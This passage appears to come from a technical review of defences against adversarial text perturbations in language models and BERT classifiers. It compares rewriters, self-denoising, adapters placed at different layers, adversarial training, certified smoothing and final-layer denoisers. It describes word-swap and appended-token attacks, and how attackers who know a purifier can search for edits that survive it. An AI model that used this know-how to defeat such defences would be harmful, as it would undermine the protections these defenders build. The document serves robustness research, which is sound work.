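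Lv and colleagues' mathematical argument for noise suppression also has a gap. The adapter turns a small displacement ε into (I + γJ)ε, where J is the Jacobian of the adapter's correction. They argue that the adapter suppresses ε because γ and J are small, but a small γJ leaves ε almost unchanged. To cancel the displacement, γJε has to be close to −ε. The bottleneck allows this in at most 512 of the 4,096 dimensions, so displacements in random directions would typically lose no more than about 6% of their length. The adapter could remove much more only if adversarial displacements lie mostly in those 512 dimensions.

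### Rewriting the text

A text rewriter can use context because it is a model of its own, which processes the whole input before the classifier's first layer. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, trained one from T5, a model that turns one text into another. They attacked the training sentences with TextFooler, which replaces one word after another, and kept every intermediate version x̂ᵢ. The rewriter T then learned to satisfy

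T(x̂ᵢ) = x and T(x) = x

so the training data cover both conditions, correcting noise and leaving clean text alone. The classifier, a BERT model, stayed as it was.

| Data set | Clean accuracy, before → after | Under TextFooler | Under DeepWordBug (character edits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.4% → 92.0% | 4.8% → 24.0% | 18.6% → 25.3% |
| AG News (news topics) | 94.9% → 94.7% | 18.2% → 73.0% | 38.9% → 49.7% |
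| MNLI (whether one sentence implies another) | 83.5% → 83.0% | 1.1% → 16.1% | 4.2% → 9.5% |

The rewriter hardly affected clean text, but on SST-2 and MNLI most attacks still succeeded. Against BAE, which uses BERT to choose replacements that suit the context, accuracy on SST-2 rose only from 33.9% to 34.2%. Gupta and colleagues suggest that BAE's replacements differ too much from TextFooler's. BAE's replacements may also be hard to recognise as noise because they fit the sentence.

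These figures include some adaptation by the attacker, who could query the rewriter and classifier together without limit to search for an edit that survived the rewriting. On SST-2, TextFooler's average number of queries rose from 95 to 137. Gupta and colleagues did not test attacks that use the rewriter's scores, and they recommend that anyone deploying it check for such attacks.

Larger rewriters protected much better against attacks. Averaged over five attacks on SST-2, accuracy was 20.4% without a rewriter, 21.9% with a 60-million-parameter one, 29.4% with the 220-million-parameter version in the table and 45.9% with a 3-billion-parameter one. Clean accuracy stayed at 92% or higher. All the rewriters act at the same early point, so the differences in accuracy come from how well they recognise and repair noise.

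Some of what the rewriter learns is specific to its training data. On AG News, a rewriter trained on film reviews raised accuracy under the TextFooler attack to 30.8%, while one trained on news raised it to 73.0%. The rewriter is also a second model that has to run for every prediction. The combined system took 95 milliseconds per input, compared with 22 for a defence that retrains the classifier.

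### Asking the model to correct its own instructions

A language model can also correct its own input. In *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions*, Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) perturbed the instruction for a task, such as a request to classify the sentiment of a review, but not the review itself. They gave Llama 3 8B or Flan-T5 Large a few examples of perturbed and corrected instructions and asked it to correct the perturbed instruction. In a second version, the model corrected its own output repeatedly until nothing changed, up to five times. In a third, they first fine-tuned the model on 2,900 pairs of perturbed and clean text.

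For comparison, they used the same pairs to train small adapters that align hidden states. The training minimised the cosine distance between the perturbed and clean instructions at the model's middle layer. They measured every method by the performance drop rate,

1 − (accuracy with the perturbed instruction / accuracy with the clean one)

averaged over two models, three classification tasks and six instructions per task:

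| Method | Drop, word swaps (TextFooler) | Drop, character edits (DeepWordBug) | Average reduction in the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.174 | 0.077 | – |
| Self-denoising, one pass | 0.130 | 0.016 | 41.7% |
| Self-denoising, repeated | 0.125 | 0.015 | 44.3% |
| Self-denoising, fine-tuned and repeated | 0.072 | 0.030 | 59.2% |
| Aligning hidden states | 0.113 | 0.053 | 33.8% |
| Majority vote over rewritten instructions | 0.130 | 0.037 | 33.3% |
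| Perplexity smoothing | 0.182 | 0.110 | −16.3% |

Self-denoising did better on average than aligning hidden states. Without fine-tuning, it removed about four fifths of the performance drop from character edits but only about a quarter of the drop from word swaps, where alignment did better. A misspelling such as "clasify" shows which word the writer intended, but a replacement word may not look like an error. Agrawal and colleagues found that word swaps also changed the instruction's meaning more.

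The fairest comparison is between alignment and the fine-tuned denoiser, since both were trained on the same pairs. The denoiser had the smaller drop for both kinds of perturbation. It also used extra passes through the model and worked examples in the prompt, so its advantage may not come from acting on the text. The extra computation is small when the same instruction is used for thousands of inputs, because the model has to correct the instruction only once.

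### What a denoiser can erase

Perplexity smoothing, the one method that made matters worse, replaces important words with alternatives that make the instruction more predictable. Its failure shows that fluent text is not necessarily the original text. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an ideal purifier that weighs both. Given a noisy text z, it assigns each possible clean text x₀ a probability proportional to

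p(x₀) · p(z | x₀)

where p(x₀) is how likely the clean text is under a language model and p(z | x₀) is how likely the noise is to turn x₀ into z.

Suppose a text correctly contains "causal", but the context gives that word a probability of 0.1 and "casual" a probability of 0.9. The purifier multiplies each probability by the chance that the word would appear as "causal", then picks the word with the larger product. If each word is assumed to turn into the other 1% of the time, the products are 0.099 for "causal" and 0.009 for "casual", so the purifier keeps "causal". If the assumed rate is 20%, the products are 0.08 and 0.18, so it changes the word to "casual". A stronger denoiser thus removes more noise but also more of what is unusual in clean text. The same paper notes that a purifier may replace a rare kind of request with a more common one.

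Other denoisers have the same problem. *NADD* (2026) describes how denoising can turn a heavily noised image into one of another class. *DiffuseDef* (2024), which denoises hidden states after a text encoder, found that more denoising steps made clean text more abstract, although words related to the topic remained. Those words are enough to classify news by topic, but not to solve an arithmetic problem, which depends on exact quantities.

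Suppressing a perturbed token can also remove information that the model needs. When Zhu and colleagues shifted attention away from outlying tokens, accuracy fell in every condition they tested, by up to 31 percentage points on GSM8K. They explain that the model uses the fragments of a misspelled word to reconstruct it. A denoiser that mutes "ins", "pi" and "rd" without restoring "inspire" therefore leaves the model unable to recover the word.

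### Training on perturbed embeddings

Adversarial training makes the model itself tolerate perturbations, without a separate denoiser. It searches for weights θ that minimise the loss under the worst perturbation of limited size:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(e + δ), y) ]

e stands for the embeddings, y for the correct label and E for the average over the training data. The inner maximum has no exact solution for a deep network, so training methods approximate it with gradient steps.

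*Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) takes a single gradient step, as Miyato and colleagues did, while fine-tuning a small set of added weights. It limits each entry of δ instead of the total length, so the step becomes

δ = ε · sign(g)

where g is again the gradient of the loss with respect to the embeddings. The linear estimate of the rise in loss is then ε Σ|gᵢ|. The paper argues that ε = 10⁻⁴ best matches realistic noise. For a token with 768 numbers, however, that limits the displacement to a length of about 0.003, which is usually far less than the distance between two words' embeddings.

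Stronger methods repeat the step K times:

δ ← Π(δ + α · g/‖g‖)

where α is the step size, g is the new gradient at e + δ, and Π shortens δ whenever it exceeds the limit. Each step needs another forward and backward pass, which makes training expensive. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, offer a faster alternative that needs no adversarial examples. For each attention layer, they compute an upper bound A[i, f, j, g] on how strongly feature g of token j can affect output feature f at position i. They add up these bounds over all positions, features and layers to get a penalty R, and train with

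(1 − λ) · L + λ · R

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. Their results for a BERT classifier on IMDB film reviews, with attacks on 1,000 test reviews, were:

| Training method | Minutes per epoch | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.48 | 92.1% | 10.3% | 5.3% |
| FreeLB (several steps) | 20.44 | 93.0% | 29.0% | 22.9% |
| PGD (several steps) | 45.56 | 93.2% | 26.0% | 18.9% |
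| FreeLB++ (more and larger steps) | 49.53 | 93.2% | 45.3% | 36.6% |
| ART | 4.52 | 91.9% | 85.3% | 78.3% |

On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, ART kept 64.5% accuracy under TextFooler, compared with 16.4% for FreeLB++. Bouri and colleagues tested ART only on classification and left larger models to future work.

None of these methods specifically removes noise in the early layers. Training on perturbed embeddings adds noise at the input but can adjust weights in every layer, so the model may suppress the displacement anywhere. ART penalises the sensitivity of all attention layers and does not perturb the embeddings, yet it did much better than the embedding-based methods. Training can also perturb later layers. A method from *Explaining the role of Intrinsic Dimensionality in Adversarial Training* (2024), which favours later layers in encoders, reached 77.9% under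 TextFooler in the same IMDB comparison.

### Filters in the first layers

Denoising blocks inside the network came from image models. Smoothing suits images because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so an isolated deviation is probably noise.

Lv and colleagues applied this idea to language models with a third component, a low-pass filter in the first few layers. The filter treats each feature of the hidden state as a signal that varies along the text, splits this signal into slow and fast variations with a Fourier transform, deletes the fast ones and transforms the rest back. A displacement at a single position contains all frequencies equally, so a filter that keeps the lowest quarter of them halves the displacement's length and spreads the remainder over neighbouring tokens.

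In text, neighbouring words often differ sharply even without noise, so such a filter also removes part of the clean signal. It spreads the remaining displacement, which reduces the advantage of acting early. It also mixes later tokens into earlier positions, which attention in a generative model normally prevents. Lv and colleagues do not report the filter's separate contribution, so their results are not evidence that smoothing in shallow layers works for text.

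### When denoising enlarges a perturbation

Denoising can increase the difference between a clean and a perturbed input. *When Does Diffusion Purification Amplify Perturbations?*, a 2026 study of images, examines purifiers that add random noise to an image and then remove it in a series of reverse steps. When the clean and adversarial images received the same random noise, they moved further apart during the early reverse steps and partly converged near the end. Perturbations injected earlier in the reverse process tended to have a larger effect on the final image.

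"Early" here refers to the denoiser's steps, not the classifier's layers. But the steps run in sequence, much as layers do, so an early difference passes through more of them. Damping the early steps changed the trade-off between preserving clean images and recovering attacked ones. When a text denoiser runs repeatedly, a wrong guess in the first pass likewise becomes input to the next. Agrawal and colleagues' results show little sign that this amplifies errors. Repeating self-denoising slightly reduced the average drop, although the drop on QNLI rose from 0.085 to 0.091.

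A purifier can look effective without restoring the original input. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that image purifiers rarely reversed a perturbation and more often weakened or redirected it. Redirecting a perturbation can stop one attack but not another, because the direction of the displacement partly determines whether the answer changes.

An attacker who knows the purifier can search for perturbations that survive it. Tests of image purifiers have often underestimated such attacks, partly because the random noise changes between the attacker's search and the final test. When *How Do Diffusion Models Improve* (2025) kept the noise fixed, the gain in robustness on CIFAR-10 was about 24%, down from nearly 70% in earlier reports. When *DiffBreak* corrected errors in the gradients used to test such purifiers and allowed for repeated submissions, the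 purifiers' robustness collapsed. A majority vote over several purified copies restored part of it. Lv and colleagues do not describe rerunning their attacks against the adapted guard, so their figures of about 90% may not hold against an attacker who targets the adapter.

### What certified smoothing guarantees

Randomised smoothing limits what any attacker can achieve, even one who knows the whole defence. In the masking version, the defender hides a random selection of words, classifies what remains, repeats this many times and takes a majority vote. The defender doesn't need to identify the perturbed words, because random masking often hides them.

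Suppose a text has n words, each copy shows k of them, and an attacker replaces R. The share of copies that show at least one replaced word is

Δ = 1 − C(n − R, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k words from n. Only these copies can change their vote. If the winning label has a share p of the votes on the clean text, it must still have a majority after the attack as long as

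p − Δ > ½

For a 20-word review with four visible words, Δ is 0.20 for one replaced word, 0.37 for two and 0.51 for three. A winning share of 0.9 therefore guarantees that no two replacements can change the label. With 16 visible words, Δ is already 0.8 for one replaced word, so even a unanimous vote doesn't guarantee the label.

The guarantee thus requires heavy masking, which makes the text hard to classify and lowers p. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (2023) addresses this by instructing the language model to fill in the masked words before it classifies the text. If that raises p, the guarantee covers more replacements. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (2024) applies the technique to classification and to defences against harmful requests, and notes that it requires neither training nor access to the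 model's weights. An attacker cannot exploit the mask-filling to break the guarantee, because a copy that hides all the replaced words is identical to a copy of the clean text with the same positions masked.

However, the guarantee covers only the majority vote, not a single run of the model, and does not ensure that the original label was correct. The derivation above assumes that the attacker replaces words without adding or removing any. Because the defender estimates p from a finite number of copies, the guarantee also holds only with a chosen level of statistical confidence. It applies to outputs, so it does not depend on whether displacements grow or shrink inside the model.

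*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) presents RESTA, a method that adds random noise to the embeddings of the user's text and combines the tokens predicted from several noisy copies. One variant only lengthens or shortens each embedding, which is meant to preserve its meaning. Normalisation largely removes changes in length, so this variant may do little unless the noise is strong enough to reverse the vector.

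### Whether the early position itself helps

Most of these results show that denoising can help, but they don't establish that its early position is the reason. ATINTER and self-denoising act before the first layer, but they first process the context with complete language models. Their success therefore doesn't show that the defended model's embeddings or shallow layers contain enough information to recognise noise. Editing the text is also practical, because a rewriter can work with any classifier without access to its weights.

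Comparing self-denoising with hidden-state alignment does not settle the question of depth either, because it contrasts two training methods more than two depths. A loss at the middle layer can train only the layers up to that one, so the aligned model may also correct the perturbation in its first few layers.

Gamma-Guard comes closest to testing the early position, because its embedding adapter raised accuracy under attack without any correction in later layers. But Lv and colleagues did not train the same adapter at layer 10, 20 or 27 for comparison. The strongest support for the early position still comes from clean patches in Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5, which use information that a denoiser lacks. To separate the effect of position from that of denoising, an experimenter would have to place the same kind of denoiser at several depths, with the same size, training data and attacks, and let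 the attacker adapt to each version.

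## Defences placed at different depths

Labiosa and colleagues nearly isolated the effect of a defence's position. They trained the same kind of small adapter at different depths of the same models and measured how each one changed accuracy on noisy text. Their results suggest that early repair is not always best, because the adapters in the first layers lowered accuracy and the only ones that did no harm were near the output.

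### The same adapter in different layers

The adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a weight matrix W fixed and adds a small trained matrix to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

B and A are thin matrices, so their product has a rank of at most r. With r = 4 and α = 8, Labiosa and colleagues adapted the attention weights of four or five neighbouring layers at a time. They trained the adapters on noisy GSM8K problems with the clean solutions as targets, using three random seeds per window, and tested them on 500 problems under six kinds of noise. The table gives the change in accuracy on noisy problems, in percentage points, compared with the same model without an adapter:

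| Adapted layers | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 (Qwen: 8–11) | −5.3 | −7.8 | not tested |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (Qwen: 20–23) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| 27–31 (Qwen: 24–27) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

The largest losses far exceed the variation between seeds, but the gains near the output are tiny. Retraining the adapters changed the result for Qwen's last window from +0.3 to −0.3. The deepest adapters are therefore better described as harmless than helpful, perhaps because little computation remains for them to change.

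A layer where a clean patch restores the answer may not be a good place for a trained adapter, but it is not necessarily the worst place. The paper goes further and concludes that the layers its diagnostics select are the worst places, which its table does not fully support. In Phi-3.5, clean patches worked best in layers 1 to 8, and adapters there lowered the score by about one point, far less than adapters in layers 10 to 14. In Llama-3, patching worked best at layer 1, but adapters in the window containing that layer did less damage than those in the next window up. In Qwen, the worst window was layers 8 to 11, which a diagnostic had marked as the best choice, but that diagnostic was a pair of statistics on weights and gradients rather than patching.

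Adapting only a few middle layers can do more damage than adapting every layer. The original sweep skipped layers 10 to 14 in Llama-3. When Labiosa and colleagues retrained the adapters and included that window, adapting it alone reduced performance by 12.2 points, compared with 9.9 for all layers. In Phi-3.5, widening the middle window from three layers to five and then seven increased the drop from 2.8 points to 5.3 and then 7.8, and adapting all 32 layers increased it only slightly more. Most of the damage seems to come from the middle of the model.

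### Why a trained correction can fail where a patch succeeds

The paper's explanation is "cascade disruption", in which an early adapter changes the hidden states of every input, including clean ones, so all later layers receive unfamiliar states. To check this, Labiosa and colleagues ran clean text through the original and adapted models. The hidden states were identical below the adapter and differed in every layer above it. The total difference was largest for the earliest windows, and windows with a larger total tended to lose more accuracy on noisy problems, with rank correlations between −0.43 and −0.66 in four models.

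With six windows per model, none of these correlations is significant on its own. Total disruption across layers is also larger for early windows partly because more layers follow them. Disruption shrinks steadily as the adapter moves to higher layers, but the loss in accuracy peaks in the middle. Disruption of later layers may contribute to the loss, but it does not explain why the earliest adapters reduced accuracy less than the middle ones.

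A patch also has an easier task than an adapter. It removes the displacement d exactly, and the experimenter applies it only to the perturbed run. An adapter must compute a correction c from the state it receives, and it acts on every input. With h as the clean state, the results are

- h + c(h) for a clean input,
- h + d + c(h + d) for a perturbed one.

A perfect adapter would have c(h) = 0 and c(h + d) = −d. But a linear c that cancels d also erases everything else along the same direction, including differences between clean inputs that the model needs.

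Any error a defence introduces on clean inputs passes through the remaining layers. With a gain of 1.05 per layer, an error of length 0.02 at layer 2 grows to about 0.09 after 30 more layers, while the same error at layer 28 grows only to 0.024 after four. This growth is the main argument for removing a perturbation early, but it also makes a defence's early mistakes more harmful.

The all-layer adapters lowered accuracy on clean problems by 8.1 points in Phi-3.5, 14.1 in Qwen and 11.4 in Llama-3, and lowered accuracy on noisy problems by about as much. They therefore did almost nothing to counter noise specifically and mostly made the models worse at arithmetic. Training on GSM8K's reference solutions could have this effect by itself. Training adapters the same way on clean problems would show how much of the loss is unrelated to correcting noise.

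### Learning rates, short answers and cut-off answers

Two of the five models in the sweep gave inconclusive results. In Gemma-2-9B, no adapter changed accuracy by more than 0.7 points. In Mistral-7B, adapters in every window lowered accuracy by 4.3 to 19.4 points, but when Labiosa and colleagues retrained one adapter at one-fifth of the learning rate, it raised accuracy by 0.13 points. They attribute Mistral's losses to the learning rate and exclude the model. However, they used the same higher rate for the other models, so it may also explain some of those models' losses in the middle layers.

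On MMLU, where the model only has to pick an option, the effect almost disappeared. Adapters in layers 10 to 14 of Phi-3.5 lowered accuracy by 1.8 points, adapters in each of its first two windows raised it by 0.4, and no window in Qwen changed it by more than 0.1. The paper suggests that damage accumulates as a model writes a long solution. If an adapter added a 0.05% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, a one-token answer would hardly be affected, but a 200-token solution would fail about 10% more often. Nobody has run the sweep on tasks of intermediate length, which would test this idea.

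An earlier version of the experiment had pointed the other way because of a scoring error. It stopped every solution after 100 tokens and counted it as wrong if it had not yet reached the final answer. An adapter that made solutions shorter could then appear to improve accuracy just because more of them finished in time. Under this limit, an adapter in layers 15 to 19 of Phi-3.5 seemed to gain 7.3 points. With 512 tokens, the same adapter lost 3.5. An early adapter in the last four layers of Qwen went from +11.6 to −7.5. (The +0.3 in the table comes from newly trained adapters in those layers.)

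That Phi-3.5 adapter was trained with a penalty for drifting away from the original model, calculated in the same way as LRD. With the longer limit, adding this penalty lowered accuracy by a further 1.2 to 3.9 points. If drift caused the drop in accuracy, penalising it should have helped, so this result is some evidence against that explanation. It does not rule the explanation out, because the penalty may also have discouraged useful corrections on noisy text.

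Labiosa and colleagues also tried a bottleneck adapter of the same form as Gamma-Guard's, placed in four layers of Qwen2.5-7B and trained on both clean and noisy text. It lowered accuracy by 9 to 11 points in all four arrangements. These figures were measured while the 100-token limit was in place, so the size of the drop is unreliable.

### Counting repairs without counting breakages

Han and colleagues report that early repairs do work in Llama-3-8B. They fine-tuned layers 3 to 5, which hold 8.2% of the model's parameters, using a loss that rewarded correct answers and aligned hidden states. This corrected 25 of 222 answers that had flipped when names or number formats changed. They also tried steering, which adds a fixed vector to the hidden states, here the average difference between the original and the reworded problems. Results for the three models were:

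| Model | Fine-tuned layers | Corrected by fine-tuning | Corrected by steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3–5 | 11.3% | 12.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0, 2 and 5 | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 12, 14 and 27 | 4.9% | 5.2% |

These percentages cover only answers that had flipped, not correct answers that the repair broke. For example, a model might get 700 of 1,000 reworded problems right. Correcting 11.3% of the 300 failures would gain 34 answers, but breaking 8% of the 700 correct ones would lose 56, and accuracy would fall by 2.2 points. Repairing about one failure in nine by fine-tuning layers 3 to 5 is therefore consistent with the adapter sweep, in which early adapters lowered Llama-3's overall accuracy.

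The recovery of −2 out of 180 from editing an MLP matrix in Qwen does not fit this way of counting. A set of answers that are all wrong cannot get worse, so the result must include some answers that were correct before the edit. Most of the edited outputs were malformed.

Han and colleagues take the order of the models as support for their three labels, since "localised" failures were the easiest to repair. The gap between Llama-3 and Mistral is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between Llama-3 and Qwen is less than two standard errors. A simpler possible explanation for the order is that Llama-3 has more borderline answers. In their own ablations, zeroing one sublayer at a randomly chosen layer corrected about 15% to 18% of flipped answers in Llama-3, 6% to 8% in Qwen and 2% to 4% in Mistral. The targeted repairs did no better in Llama-3 and Qwen, and only slightly better in Mistral.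 However, the ablation figures come from just 60 problems per model.

The repairs are also weak evidence about depth, because the fine-tuned layers differ from model to model and nobody fine-tuned late layers in Llama-3 for comparison. A single steering vector can remove only the displacement that different problems share. Corrections specific to each problem did far better, both in the clean patches of Llama-3 and in Hu and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-32B.

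### Adversarial training at different points

In adversarial training, the experimenter can choose where to add the perturbations. Slim and colleagues compared three points in DeepSC, a communication model that encodes a sentence with three Transformer layers, compresses it, sends it over a simulated noisy radio channel and reconstructs it. They changed each number by at most 0.3 and scored the reconstruction with BLEU-1, which measures word overlap on a scale from 0 to 1.

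Without a defence, an attack on the embeddings reduced the score to about 0.71 on European Parliament speeches, and an attack on the encoder's output reduced it to about 0.10. The table gives the change in score that each defence produced:

| Training perturbations added to | No attack | Attack on embeddings | Attack on encoder output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | −0.086 | +0.149 | +0.615 |
| Encoder output | −0.26 | −0.444 | +0.537 |

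Training at the embeddings protected both the embeddings and the encoder's output. It protected the encoder's output better than training there did. Training at the encoder's output made attacks on the embeddings much more harmful, with a loss of 0.587 on British parliamentary speeches.

Part of the reason is that a perturbed embedding passes through the encoder, so training on it exposes all the later layers to displaced states. A perturbation added after the encoder never passes through it, so the encoder does not learn to handle displaced inputs. This explains why the training did not protect the model, but not why it made the model more vulnerable. One possibility is that training favoured an encoder with larger outputs, because a fixed change of 0.3 matters less when added to a larger number. Such an encoder might also enlarge any displacement that reaches it from the embeddings. Slim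 and colleagues leave tests of amplification to future work.

The third point was the compressed signal, which has 16 numbers per token instead of 128. Attacks there lowered the score by only about 0.04, so a defence had little to gain. Before running any attacks, the researchers calculated the linear estimate of the rise in loss, ε Σ|gᵢ|, at each point on clean text. This estimate correctly ranked the three points by vulnerability, with the encoder's output the most vulnerable. The ranking also means that attacks with the same ε are not equally strong at different depths. Training at both the embeddings and the encoder's output kept most of the protection and avoided much of the failure against embedding attacks.

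The same methods failed when Slim and colleagues replaced the decoder with a sentiment classifier. Undefended classifiers reached 83% to 88% accuracy on clean text, but those trained with perturbations at the embeddings, the encoder's output or both scored 49% to 50% because they gave every sentence the same label. Training with perturbations at the compressed signal preserved clean accuracy, but under embedding attacks those classifiers scored lower than undefended ones, by 5 to 11 points on film reviews and about 31 on Yelp reviews. The researchers suspect that a perturbation size of 0.3 was too large for a two-class task. Their evidence for defending upstream therefore comes from sentence reconstruction in one small model.

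### Protecting one token or many

A defence also has to cover the right token positions. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, studied classifiers built from generative models, which read their label from the last token. The attacks append ten tokens to the text. The defence leaves the model's weights alone and trains a correction at one layer:

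h ← h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

R selects 64 directions of the hidden state, and the formula replaces the state's components along those directions with a learned function, Wh + b. During training, an optimiser perturbs the hidden states at the same layer or an earlier one, and the correction is adjusted to preserve the right label on both clean and perturbed inputs.

Protecting only the last token at the last layer failed. At layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, an optimised attack succeeded 61% of the time when the correction covered one token and 26% when it covered 20. Clean accuracy stayed the same. He and colleagues explain this with a lower bound on the change in the next layer's attention output at the last position. If Δₜ is the displacement of an unprotected token, the change is at least

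‖Σ aₜVΔₜ‖ − (error from changed attention weights) − (error left at the last token)

Even a perfectly corrected last token therefore takes in the perturbation again when it attends to its neighbours. The bound is informative only if the first term is larger than the other two. The bound also cannot explain the failure at the last layer, because no attention follows it. By then the last token has already absorbed the perturbation, and the low-rank correction apparently could not remove it.

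When the researchers kept the 20-token window but changed the layer at which they applied the correction, late layers did much worse than early or middle ones. An appended attack affects the same ten positions at every layer, because earlier tokens never attend to it. Spread to more positions therefore cannot explain why correcting before the late layers works better. The reason may be the way the perturbation changes as it passes through the layers.

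Applying the correction at layer 8 of 32, with a window of 120 tokens, cut the attack's success rate against a Llama-3.1-8B film-review classifier from 97% to 15%, while clean accuracy stayed at 98%. The success rate fell from 99% to 26% in Qwen2.5-3B, where clean accuracy dropped by two points, and from 97% to 33% in Pythia-1.4B, where it dropped by three. Very short inputs were harder to protect, and more than half of the attacks still succeeded on a password-matching task with 12 to 20 tokens of text. Each success rate comes from 100 texts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

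Perturbing hidden states during training may also work better than perturbing embeddings. In the film-review tests, He and colleagues found that attacks succeeded 2% to 14% of the time after full-model training with perturbations at layer 4 or 8, compared with 8% to 35% after training with perturbed embeddings. However, the embedding method updated only small adapters, so depth was not the only difference.

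Differences in tasks, training and attacks may explain why these results seem to contradict the adapter sweep, where the deepest layers were the safest. He and colleagues measured single-label decisions, and early adapters also did little harm in the sweep on MMLU, which is multiple-choice. They also trained their models directly to answer clean inputs correctly. Their attacks defeated the undefended models almost every time, so a defence could gain far more than it could against typos in an arithmetic problem. Early or middle layers may be good places to defend a classifier but risky places to adapt a model that has to write out a long solution.

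### Denoising after the last layer

Two defences for BERT classifiers wait until the text has passed through every layer. *DiffuseDef*, from 2024, puts a denoiser between the encoder and the classification head. Its training adds random noise z to clean final states,

hₜ = √ᾱₜ · h + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · z

where a smaller ᾱₜ means more noise, and teaches one extra Transformer layer to predict z. At test time, it makes ten slightly noised copies of the text's final states, removes predicted noise in five steps and averages the results.

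Adding the denoiser to an adversarially trained BERT model raised accuracy under TextFooler from 54.7% to 84.5% on AG News, from 44.2% to 82.1% on IMDB and from 45.6% to 66.7% on QNLI. Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. In the same tests, Gupta and colleagues' text rewriter, which acts before the first layer, reached 68.0%, 25.0% and 43.0% respectively. The late denoiser's results include the effect of adversarial training, but the method still reached 80.3% on AG News without it. A denoiser therefore does not need to act early to be effective, at least in this kind of classifier.

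On average, *DiffuseDef* reduced the distance between clean and adversarial states by only 15%, from 12.53 to 10.66, so moving the perturbed state back towards the clean one does not fully explain the gain. Some of the gain may come from random noise, which makes the model's scores harder for an attacker to interpret. TextFooler uses those scores to decide which word to change, and on AG News it needed 877 queries on average instead of 426. An attack with access to the model's gradients left 59.4% accuracy, lower than under TextFooler but well above the 19.6% for adversarial training alone, so obscuring the scores cannot be the whole explanation.

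The other late defence is principal component removal, which Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, apply to the final-layer vectors of each text. If X holds one vector per token and v₁ is the direction along which these vectors are largest overall, the method computes

X ← X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ

If three tokens have the vectors (10, 1), (10, −1) and (10, 0), their dominant direction is (1, 0). Taking it out leaves (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0), which removes what the tokens share and keeps their differences. The rationale for this defence is that a few dominant directions give attackers an easy way to move many texts across the decision boundary.

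On the SST-2 film reviews, this raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 6.3% to 30.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 92.1% to 90.9%. Accuracy also rose by 17 points under TextBugger and 22 under PWWS. In Qwen2.5, a generative model, the same step raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 5.7% to 9.1% and did not help against the other two attacks. Removing three directions worked somewhat better (13.2% under TextFooler), but removing five lowered clean accuracy from 93.5% to 87.6%. Wang and colleagues suggest that perturbations in generative models spread over more directions. They fine-tune the whole model with the removal step in place, so the earlier layers can adapt to it and may provide some of the protection.

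Defences at the final layer suit classifiers because only the readout comes after that layer. In a model that writes a long answer, a denoiser at the final layer could correct the next token but leave the perturbation in the lower layers, where it would affect every later token.

### The defences side by side

The table gives representative results. Its rows are not a ranking, because the tasks, perturbations and starting accuracies differ. Changes are in percentage points unless otherwise noted.

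| Defence | Depth | Perturbation | Gain under perturbation | Change on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapters, three models | Worst window, between layers 5 and 14 | Six kinds of noise, GSM8K | −5.3 to −7.8 | not reported |
| LoRA adapters, same models | Last four or five layers | Same | +0.2 to +1.1 | not reported |
| LoRA adapters, same models | All layers | Same | −8.6 to −13.6 | −8.1 to −14.1 |
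| Fine-tuning, Llama-3-8B | Layers 3–5 | New names and number formats, GSM8K | 11.3% of failures corrected | not reported |
| Adversarial training, DeepSC | Embeddings | Vectors added to embeddings | +0.149 BLEU | −0.086 BLEU |
| Adversarial training, DeepSC | Encoder output | Vectors added to embeddings | −0.444 BLEU | −0.26 BLEU |
| Low-rank correction, Llama-3.1-8B | Layer 8 of 32 | Ten optimised tokens at the end | Attack success down from 97% to 15% | 0 |
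| Diffusion denoiser, BERT with adversarial training | After the last layer | TextFooler, AG News | +29.8 | −0.2 |
| Component removal, BERT | Last layer | TextFooler, SST-2 | +24.1 | −1.2 |
| Component removal, Qwen2.5 | Last layer | TextFooler, SST-2 | +3.4 | −2.0 |
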